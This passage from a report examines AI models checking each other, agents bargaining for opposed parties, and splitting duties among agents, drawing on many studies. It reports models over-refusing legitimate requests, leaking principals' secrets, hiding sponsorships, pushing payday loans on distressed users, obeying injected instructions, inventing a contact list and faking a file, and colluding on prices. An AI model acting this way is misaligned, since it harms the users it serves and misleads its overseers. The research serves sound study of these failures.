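
For nine judges this gives 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Models' errors may differ more when the checking is open-ended. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined how Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether long pieces of work met written requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Even a 16% overlap can be well above chance. If two checkers each got 10% of items wrong independently, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that at least one got wrong. The models also differed in strictness. A strict checker mostly errs by rejecting good work and a lenient one by accepting bad work, so their errors fall on different items. Pairing them catches more errors in the work but also sends more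 good work back.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt that another company's model will solve the problem. The study had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

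The joint-miss formula shows how this can happen. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% when the correlation is 0.36 and 8.2% when it is 0.26. But if the model from the other family accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, both accept 9.5%, so a small difference in ability can cancel most of the benefit of using a different family. Across all the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

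### Reviewers from the same model and from another

Neither model in that experiment had written the claims, so the result may understate the benefit of an outside checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with models checking answers that they or other models had produced. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families and least when a model checked itself. It also helped more on mathematical and logical problems than on questions of fact.

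More capable models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers as correct. Lu and colleagues suggest this is partly because newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Those checks have already missed any error that remains in the answer, so asking the model to check again adds little.

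Song compared reviewers directly, using 30 artefacts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten sets of conditions.

In the main comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64 (42.7%). By the joint-miss formula, the correlation between Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses was about 0.31. If their misses had been independent, the two models would have found about 96 errors together.

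Results varied a lot across the three runs of each condition. Claude's fresh sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figure comes from one of the better combinations. But even the worst mixed pair found 44.7% of the errors, slightly more than the best pair of Claude sessions.

This doesn't prove that the difference between the models helped, because GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76 of 145 errors and a mixed pair found 82 of the same 145, but the difference is not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, scored below a fresh session of Claude. Claude did better than the outside models on code, but all of them did better than Claude on tutorials.

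About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their own knowledge, and most of those were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. In a pharmacy, a screening model could similarly reject a correct prescription because the drug reached the market after the model's training ended.

The study has other weaknesses. Song worked alone, and nobody can verify Claude's own reviews because the records contain no raw output. A program matched complaints to planted errors, and no one audited its results. It compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

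*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it matters which model writes the code and which reviews it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems, then reviewed their own programs and each other's. The reviewer could rewrite a program but couldn't run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
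|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Codex's programs improved a lot when Codex reviewed them, so a copy of the same model can be a useful checker. Review by a different model made Claude's programs worse. Programs that Codex wrote and Claude reviewed were still slightly less reliable than those Claude wrote alone, so a user who cared only about correctness would have done best to have Claude write the programs without review.

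Much of the damage came from letting the reviewer rewrite the work. A pharmacist who doubts a prescription usually calls the doctor instead of changing the drug herself. If Codex had only been allowed to raise objections, it would not have broken 13 working programs itself, although Claude might have acted on some of its bad objections.

### The dispute over self-preference

A hospital might also ask a model to choose between two drafts, one of which the model wrote itself. Researchers have often found that AI judges choose their own answers more than they should, a bias called self-preference. Critics reply that much of this apparent favouritism comes from the difficulty of the task.

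When an AI judge picks its own wrong answer over a better one, it may be favouring its own work. It may also be unable to tell which answer is better, since it has already failed to answer the question correctly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge picks the replacement as often as it picked its own answer, self-preference can't be the reason.

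Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time on one set of exam questions, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it picked the replacements. Qwen2.5 72B picked its own 62% of the time, 19 points more often than it picked the replacements. Across four earlier studies that the researchers repeated, difficulty explained about 90% of the measured self-preference. Half of the results lost statistical significance, but larger models still tended to show some bias.

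*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. It measured how often each model chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Two other AI models decided which answers were equally good, so some of the apparent bias may be a difference in preferences between judges. Still, the results suggest that a developer should test the model it plans to use instead of assuming that every model favours itself.

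Labels can also bias a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rated one another's choices. The choices contained no text by the models, so writing style could not reveal who had made them. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. Scores were 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label read "your own selection" than when it named another language model. Whether the judge had actually made the selection did not affect the score.

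This seems to contradict the finding that labels barely affected ratings of code. The tasks may explain part of the gap, because a judge has less evidence when it rates a story's originality than when it reads a program. The gap is also smaller than it looks, since a shift of 0.43 points is 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and the ratings of code could move by up to about 5% of theirs. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the scores for feasibility. Leaving the label out has no downside, so a hospital should do so whatever the size of the effect.

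The argument about difficulty also applies to the medical image study. A model's own errors fall on questions it finds hard, while another model's errors may fall on questions it finds easy, so the model could accept more of its own errors without favouring them. This distinction matters to a researcher studying the cause of the bias, but much less to a patient, who gets the wrong drug either way. For an instance that screens for errors, the gaps it shares with the instance it checks are probably a bigger problem than self-preference.

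### What each remedy can catch

The hospital should run every screen in a new conversation that contains the patient's notes and the draft, but not the drafting instance's reasoning. This removes the bias that comes from seeing the draft in the model's own turn and gives the model another chance to notice slips.

Catching errors caused by a gap in the model's training requires a checker with different knowledge, which may be another company's model. The hospital should choose it by testing each candidate on a mix of prescriptions that the drafting model got right and wrong, and counting the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because it includes errors that the drafting model would never make. If no outside model does better on this test than a fresh instance of the drafting model, paying for one makes little sense.

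Some errors will get past every model. An ordinary program can compare each dose with the maximum in a drug database, or check the drug against the patient's recorded allergies. It doesn't depend on what a language model learned, and it applies the rule the same way to every prescription. Such checks are most useful where models overlook simple errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in scientific papers, many of them simple contradictions, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the summary and 2.25 times in the results. Two open models found 12% of the errors, and 22% when told to cross-check the paper. Both models are well behind the current best, but checking whether two copies of a number match doesn't require a language model.

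Models can also do some mechanical checking if the questions are narrow enough. Jin and colleagues had a model answer each image question twice and turned any disagreement between the answers into one question of fact, such as which lung contains the shadow. A fresh instance answered that question from the image without seeing either answer, and its observation decided whether the first answer stood. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the correct ones. A hospital could similarly ask a model for the patient's kidney function and the dose limit at that level, and have a program compare them with the draft prescription, instead of asking the model whether the prescription looks right.

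Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that needs no answer key. They ask a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If it accepts both claims, it must be wrong about one of them. The test can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, so it would be better for finding unreliable screening models than for approving good ones.

All these checks rely on the patient's record. If the record leaves out a drug the patient buys without a prescription, no model or program that reads only the record can discover that the new drug is unsafe to take with it. Dixon's auditors had a similar problem with forged invoices. Someone has to ask the patient what else they take. That person should also know what the automatic screen can't catch, because people may check less carefully when they expect another check to follow, as the early-career nurses in the 2026 trial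 did.

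## One AI system serving parties with opposed interests

An AI system that negotiates can face the conflict of a lawyer with two opposed clients, which a model that screens prescriptions does not.

Suppose Nora is selling her car. She asks for $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she is in a hurry. Sam would pay up to $14,000. Any price between $12,000 and $14,000 is acceptable to both, and each wants most of the $2,000 difference. Both want an AI agent to bargain for them. The person an agent acts for is its principal.

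A single instance could bargain for both Nora and Sam, like the lawyer who negotiated for Anna and Ben. It would have read both limits, and every price it proposed would favour one of them. A lawyer can't forget what Anna told her, but it takes almost no effort to start a second instance that has read only Sam's instructions. Unless Nora and Sam want a mediator, they have little reason to share an instance.

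Nora and Sam could instead each use their own instance of the same model. They would then resemble opposing clients of two lawyers in one firm, an arrangement the imputation rule forbids. The two instances would be far more alike than two lawyers, although, unlike colleagues, they would share nothing from their conversations unless somebody connected them, for example through a common memory.

The company that supplies Sam's agent may also have a stake in what he buys, for example if a car dealer pays it for referrals. Sam is then like an investor taking advice from an analyst who works for the underwriter. Keeping instances of the AI separate doesn't help, because the supplier can tell every instance to favour the dealer.

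### Keeping a seller's secret

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests whether agents stay loyal under pressure. Its benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 tasks. In each, a model receives private instructions from its principal and then talks to another AI model, which plays the other party and may probe, flatter or invent deadlines. The benchmark covers six kinds of failure, shown here with examples adapted to Nora's sale.

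| Failure | What Nora's agent does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Tells Sam that she would take $12,000 |
| Capitulation | Accepts $11,500 because Sam threatens to walk away |
| Posture | Mentions no figure but lets Sam know she is keen to sell |
| Authoring | Writes "willing to take $12k" in the advertisement |
| Moderation | Names people who saw the car's accident and asked for privacy |
| Over-refusal | Refuses to summarise Nora's own notes for her |

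Li and Shi included over-refusal because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the tasks under three sets of instructions. Nine models each failed in fewer than 20% of cases, and another failed in 46%. The other three, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54% to 75%, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. Those three leaked in 3% of cases, compared with 12% for the nine better models. On new tasks, the better models they retested leaked in 18% of cases.

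Instructing agents to be loyal did not reliably reduce failures. Li and Shi wrote seven rules, which included treating the other party as a stranger whose urgency is a bargaining tactic. In a single run, Qwen3-32B's failures fell from 25% to 12% with the rules, but Claude Sonnet's rose from 19% to 22%. Overall, the rules made no clear difference to the nine better models and made the three worst ones worse. Agents also began to mistake their own principals for the stranger. They did so in 9 of 12 cases in a separate test, and in 3 once a label on each message identified the reader.

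A principal can lose all the available gain if its agent reveals its limit. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) used a scripted counterparty that exploits whatever the agent reveals. A simple rule-based agent won 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu had the agent state its principal's limit in one added sentence, the agent won nothing, because the counterparty offered exactly that limit and held to it. Against such a buyer, Nora's car would sell for $12,000. Liu made the counterparty harsh because AI models often fail to exploit a limit they know, but a human buyer might well exploit it.

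The 17 open models that Liu tested disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached a duty that agency law would impose on a human agent, such as keeping confidences or getting approval when required. A company that judged its agents by how many deals they closed would count all of these agreements as successes.

### One agent with several users

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models that each served several simulated colleagues at once. In one task, the agent guarded confidential data, such as salaries, that only some users were allowed to see. Other users tried to persuade it to reveal the data, for example by falsely claiming permission.

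Privacy tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score was 99.7 out of 100 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. A mediator that knew Nora's and Sam's limits could pass a short test and then reveal one of them late in a long negotiation.

Some models protected secrets by being unhelpful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness, so a model can do well on both.

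Nearly all the models also became less accurate when users gave conflicting instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. Yang and colleagues note that developers mostly train models on conversations with a single user. Chat software also usually has only one slot for the user, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages in it, labeled by name.

These tasks had right answers because the researchers specified who outranked whom and who could see what. Nora doesn't outrank Sam, and no rule fixes a fair price for her car. An agent that followed every instruction would still have to choose between proposing $12,500 and $13,500, so an agent shared by opposed parties faces a harder problem than this benchmark measures.

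### Training an agent to leak less

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tried to train models to be loyal instead of asking them to be. The 10,298 examples in their benchmark, LoyalAgent-Bench, cover both leaks to the other party and manipulation by it, such as fake endorsements that push an agent towards a bad choice.

During training on leaks, the model writes a reply, and a second model that has seen only the conversation tries to work out the principal's secrets. Each secret has a weight from 1 to 3 for how much harm its disclosure would do. Leakage is the weighted share that the second model can recover:

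leakage = sum of (weight × share recovered) / sum of weights

If a reply reveals Nora's minimum price (weight 3) but not her deadline (weight 2), the leakage is 3/5. The model's reward is the usefulness of the reply, from 0 to 1, minus half the leakage. If nothing leaks, a fully useful reply earns 1 and a useless refusal earns 0, so the model can't do well by refusing.

| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
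|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |

Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19%, so the small trained models came close to much larger ones. Most of the improvement remained against an opponent that was not used in training.

An agent might also leak less information by lying more often. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of them, with similar rates before and after training. But they measured leakage one reply at a time, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that leakage could build up over a long conversation.

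After training, the models were still easier to manipulate than Claude Opus 4.8. When the material included planted claims, they chose the right option 66% to 80% of the time, compared with 88% for Opus 4.8.

Li and Shi concluded that leaks and refusals trade off against each other, because every method they tried reduced one but increased the other. The trade-off was probably a limit of their methods. Huang and colleagues' training cut Qwen3-4B's over-refusals on PrincipalBench from 42% to 11%, while leaks went from 12% to 10%.

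Loyalty may be harder to reconcile with honesty. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Huang and colleagues' models made few misleading statements, which suggests that this conflict is avoidable, at least in short exchanges.

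### Sponsored flights and payday loans

An agent that keeps every secret from Nora may still steer Sam towards the dealer who pays its supplier. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of conflict by having 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. The booking company's standing instructions encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but didn't require it. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

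Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed it, although it was one of the models least likely to recommend sponsored flights.

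Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open models and two from OpenAI. They also tested short requests added to the customer's message. The most effective was to have the model list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With it, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to 0% for OpenAI's.

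This is less impressive than it sounds, because the request also told the model how to choose, and a customer who only wants the cheapest flight needs little advice. Telling the model to serve only the customer is closer to a duty of loyalty, but it worked less well. When the researchers put that in the company's instructions, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 45% to 26%. In Wu and colleagues' version of this test, GPT-5.1 recommended sponsored flights even more often.

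The most worrying result concerned payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. Maier and colleagues told models to promote three of these lenders and then had a user describe financial distress. The open models promoted the loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers argue that better-informed users wouldn't solve this problem, but they didn't test the table request in this case. They may well be right, since a neutral table of the three lenders would still give the user no alternative to a payday loan.

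These experiments show how readily a model goes along with a company that has a conflict of interest, but not that models favour sponsors when nobody asks them to. The size of the company's commission hardly mattered. When Maier and colleagues raised it from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points, whereas raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points.

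Unlike a doctor who profits from the drugs they dispense, a model has no income. The motive belongs to the company, which in these experiments acted on it through a written instruction. This should make the conflict easier to police than an analyst's unspoken bias, because a regulator could demand to see the instructions. A preference the company had trained into the model would be harder to find.

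### A duty of loyalty for suppliers

A human agent who takes a secret commission breaches a duty of loyalty to the principal. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that Congress should impose a similar duty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. They think existing agency law probably doesn't cover these companies, because it treats software as the user's instrument and expects a principal to control the agent directly, which users of these products don't do.

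Under their proposal, a company would have four obligations:

- disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent
- not steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests
- use the data it gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to more
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated, and would start with fields such as health care and finance. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, because users can't see the options an agent passed over. In experiments on human advisers, disclosure also sometimes made advice worse.

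Senator Mark Warner has proposed a broader law, the AI AGENT Act. His office released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, and he introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The Stanford brief, published in August, still calls it a draft. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

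The bill would make large online platforms give users' chosen agents the same access that users have. In return, companies that supply agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. They would have to avoid self-dealing, follow users' instructions, keep auditable records, and not use customers' data for advertising. Users couldn't waive these duties. The FTC could deregister a company that broke them and seek penalties for each user affected.

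If Sam's agent came from a registered company, these duties should stop it from taking the dealer's money to steer him. It is less clear how far they would cover an assistant that belongs to the platform, like the one in the flight experiments, although the bill would require the FTC to write special rules for agents affiliated with platforms.

### Objections to the duty

In 2019 Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticised a similar plan for social media companies in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They argued that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that depends on targeted advertising can't put its users first without giving up its business model. They also worried that the idea would distract from the companies' market power.

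Genasci Smith and colleagues point to health care and finance, where companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders. These examples are only partly reassuring, because doctors are supposed to put patients first, yet many in Taiwan and Japan prescribed more of what was profitable for them. A duty of loyalty will probably work better if the law also bans the payments that tempt companies to breach it. Katherine Sheriff and Christopher Savage, lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, expect the bill to push suppliers from advertising towards subscriptions and flat fees, which would remove some of the temptation.

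Sheriff and Savage also raise practical problems. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a very expensive one, the supplier may have been disloyal, or the agent may have misunderstood. A seller could also hide instructions to the agent in a web page (prompt injection). In Liu's tests, models followed instructions planted in the other party's messages in 5% to 57% of cases. The bill doesn't settle whether the user, the seller, the platform or the supplier should bear the resulting loss.

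Enforcement would be difficult too. A user who pays $40 too much for a hotel probably won't notice, and wouldn't sue over that amount. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore propose that companies report harmful incidents to the FTC, rather than relying on private lawsuits. But a company can't report steering that it hasn't detected, and it has little reason to look for it. The FTC could send test customers with known preferences, much as researchers sent simulated patients to doctors in China.

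An agent's loyalty to one person can also hurt another. If Nora's agent considered only her interests, it would have a reason to hide the car's faults from Sam. A human agent may keep a client's lowest price secret but may not lie about the gearbox, and a law for AI agents would need the same limit.

### Should both sides be allowed to use one model?

A strict version of the lawyers' imputation rule would stop Nora and Sam from using agents built on the same model unless both agreed.

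The best argument for such a rule is that Nora can't see what the supplier does with her secrets. The supplier may hold the records of both conversations, and she has only its word that it keeps them apart. Robert Half was in a similar position when a lawyer who knew its defence strategy moved to its opponents' law firm. The supplier might also earn a fee on each completed sale, which would give it a reason to prefer a quick deal to one that is good for either side.

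Two copies of a model also have the same gaps in their knowledge. Opposed lawyers are useful partly because each looks for what the other would rather leave out. If neither agent knows that this type of gearbox often fails, Sam's agent won't ask about it and Nora's agent can't disclose it.

Sam could also run his own copy of the model Nora's agent uses, give it a seller's instructions and try a hundred ways of getting it to reveal its lowest price. If one worked, he could use it on Nora's agent. No one can rehearse this way against a human lawyer, who can't be copied. But imputation wouldn't prevent it, because Sam could rehearse on Nora's model and then use a different model as his own agent.

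The strongest argument against the rule is that it would often make people switch suppliers, perhaps to one with a worse model. Suppose three suppliers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and people choose between them independently. Both sides would have the same supplier in 38% of negotiations (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), and in each of these one person would have to switch. Liu cites trials by Anthropic in which agents traded on behalf of employees. The quality of the model affected prices, and the employees didn't notice the difference. If Nora and Sam use the same model, at least neither has the weaker agent.

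The reasons for the lawyers' rule also apply less well to models, because a lawyer who is screened from a case still remembers what the former client told her, while a new instance of a model never had the other side's secrets.

A ban on opposing parties using the same model therefore seems too broad, as long as the agents can't collude. Researchers could test this by having a model bargain many times, with the same seller's instructions each time, against copies of itself and against other models of similar ability. If sellers got worse prices against copies, the case for a ban would be stronger.

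It would make more sense to apply imputation to the company that runs the agents. If one company runs both sides' agents, it should count as a single lawyer acting for both sides whenever the agents share a memory, its staff can use both sets of records, or its income depends on the deal. It could avoid this by removing those links and letting an outsider verify that it had. Two companies that rent the same model and keep separate records would count as separate firms, as long as the model's developer couldn't use those records either.

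## Dividing duties among AI agents

When a company splits the handling of a payment between two clerks, each clerk has their own login, memory, training, pay and reputation. Two AI agents may differ in only one of these, so a company that gives them separate roles has to decide which differences it needs.

### What makes an agent a separate party

Suppose a furniture maker uses three agents to pay its timber and tool vendors. A purchasing agent registers vendors and places orders. A payments agent matches each bill with the order and delivery record, then pays it. A checking agent compares the bank statement with the ledger. Maria, the finance manager, set up all three.

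The table shows what each kind of difference between the agents adds to the four protections.

| What differs | Need for an accomplice | Removal of a motive | Independent second look | Separate loyalties and confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | Nothing | A little | Nothing |
| Instance | Nothing | Nothing | Catches some slips | Keeps conversations apart |
| Account | A thief must get past two agents | Nothing | Nothing | Keeps files apart |
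| Model | One trick is less likely to fool both | Nothing | May catch gaps in training | Nothing |
| AI supplier | One supplier's fault is less likely to reach both | Limits one supplier's interest | Depends on the models | No supplier holds all the records |
| Accountable person | A dishonest manager needs help | Works if the second person gains nothing from approvals | Adds human judgement, if the person looks | Works if the two people serve different principals |

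Giving one agent a different prompt for each duty separates the duties least. An agent with one login could follow purchasing instructions in the morning and checking instructions in the afternoon, but it would still be able to register a false vendor, pay it and reconcile the account. Separate instances don't share a conversation, so the checking agent might notice a mistake that the payments agent made. But if both use the same login, either can still do the other's job.

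Separate accounts, each with its own permissions, are the first real obstacle to theft. A thief can deceive a payments agent with a forged bill. But if that agent can pay only registered vendors and can't register them itself, the thief also has to deceive the purchasing agent, which registers them. Two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a forgery that fools one agent has a good chance of fooling the other. Using a different model for each agent reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

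Two models from one AI supplier can still fail together, for example if the supplier releases a faulty update to both. The supplier might also have a commercial interest in one of the vendors. Using a second supplier for the checking agent limits both problems.

None of this protects the company from Maria. She can edit the instructions of all three agents, widen their permissions and tell the checking agent to ignore payments to a firm she owns. Like Rita Crundwell in Dixon, she needs no accomplice, even if the company uses a second AI supplier. For ordinary software, Sandhu proposed preventing any one programmer from changing all the programs. In this company, someone other than Maria should control the checking agent's instructions, its permissions and its access to the bank statement.

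Giving the checking agent a separate owner would also help if Maria were honest but under pressure. If her bonus depends on paying bills quickly, she might tell the checking agent to raise fewer queries, and it would follow her instructions even though it has no bonus of its own. For most companies, separate accounts and separate owners are probably more useful than a second model, and they cost less.

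### How organisations divide agents now

Few organisations have built anything like the furniture maker's system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), drew on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents. It found that organisations often have several agents but rarely connect them on purpose.

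The main exception is coding tools, in which one agent splits a job and hands the parts to temporary worker agents. Some customer service systems have an agent that sorts queries and passes each one to a specialist agent, but often only one agent is active at a time. The software company ServiceNow offers an "orchestrator" agent that coordinates specialised agents across a company's departments.

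These arrangements divide work for speed or expertise rather than to separate duties. An orchestrator that starts its workers, instructs them and collects their results has much the same control over them as Nick Leeson had over his back office in Singapore. A worker agent that reviews code for the orchestrator may catch mistakes, but it's a weak check on the orchestrator.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations share under common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. The furniture maker can impose whatever controls it likes on its own agents. Once a vendor's agent sends the bills, the furniture maker needs the vendor's cooperation to impose some of those controls.

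### Identities, permissions and logs

If all three agents log in as "finance", the ledger won't show which one changed a vendor's bank details. Reid and colleagues recommend that every running instance have its own lasting identity, tied to a named person who answers for it. They also advise against letting agents use an employee's login.

Requiring different names isn't enough to separate duties, however. In Sandhu's cheque office, the computer rejects Tom if his name is already on the voucher. But a company can start a new AI instance under a new name in seconds, so requiring two differently named agents to handle each payment would provide very little protection. The computer should also compare the accounts, models and owners behind the names.

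Each agent's permissions should cover only its own step, and the agent that keeps the books shouldn't be able to alter the logs, for the reason behind AC-5. But narrow permissions can fail if agents act on each other's requests. If the payments agent fulfills every request from the purchasing agent, the purchasing agent can in effect make payments. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues suggest passing on less authority at each handoff and checking it again at every sensitive action, instead of once at the start.

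These checks belong in the payment software or at the bank. Jing (2026) found in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that instructing a model to seek approval is a weaker safeguard than enforcing approval outside the model.

It also helps if agents exchange forms instead of free text. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as a sentence, and a booking agent fills the gaps by assuming that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. It books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking would not have gone ahead until someone filled in the airport and cabin class. In a payment system, an ordinary program could check a form's amount, currency and order number without relying on a model to interpret a paragraph.

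Logs should record what each agent did, the messages it exchanged and the intermediate results it used. Such logs are good evidence of what an agent did, though they are poor evidence that the documents it relied on were true. An example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of it. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed.

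Four agents spent four days looking for a list that people repeatedly told them did not exist. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. For the same reason, the furniture maker's checking agent should get its statements directly from the bank, not from a folder that the payments agent can write to.

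### What a human signature adds

A person who signs off a payment restores a deterrent that agents lack, because she can lose her job or face prosecution. But her signature is a weak safeguard if she has no time to check what she is signing.

Suppose the furniture maker's agents prepare 2,000 payments a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight hours each. If the company sends the reviewer only payments above $10,000, payments to new vendors and changes of bank details, she might have 60 a day, which would take five hours. The software should add up payments to each vendor over a month, so that a $30,000 bill split into four payments still reaches her.

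The remaining 1,940 payments go through with no human check, so the company also needs to sample them. Otherwise, small errors may never reach anyone who could notice them.

Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who approve many machine decisions in a row come to trust the machine too much and may lose the skill to judge its work. They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload, slowing the agents when reviews pile up, and planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent and reverse its actions, because someone who can only approve or complain is a weak check. Being unable to stop an agent is even worse for an owner who takes the blame for it.

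### Collusion in a simulated market

Separate accounts and owners don't guarantee that agents will act independently. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all AI agents representing different companies. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the paper took $90 as the competitive price. In each of 30 rounds, buyers bid and sellers named asking prices. When a bid met an asking price, the lot sold at the midpoint.

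In the basic version, the sellers all ran on GPT-4.1 and could message each other. In other versions, the researchers removed messaging, changed the models, or put the sellers under different kinds of pressure.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, with messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| All sellers on GPT-4.1, mixed buyers | $91.44 | $603 |
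| Three sellers on GPT-4.1 and two on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mixed buyers | $89.37 | $638 |
| All sellers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mixed buyers | $88.63 | $536 |
| Overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Overseer and pressure for profit | $96.16 | $450 |

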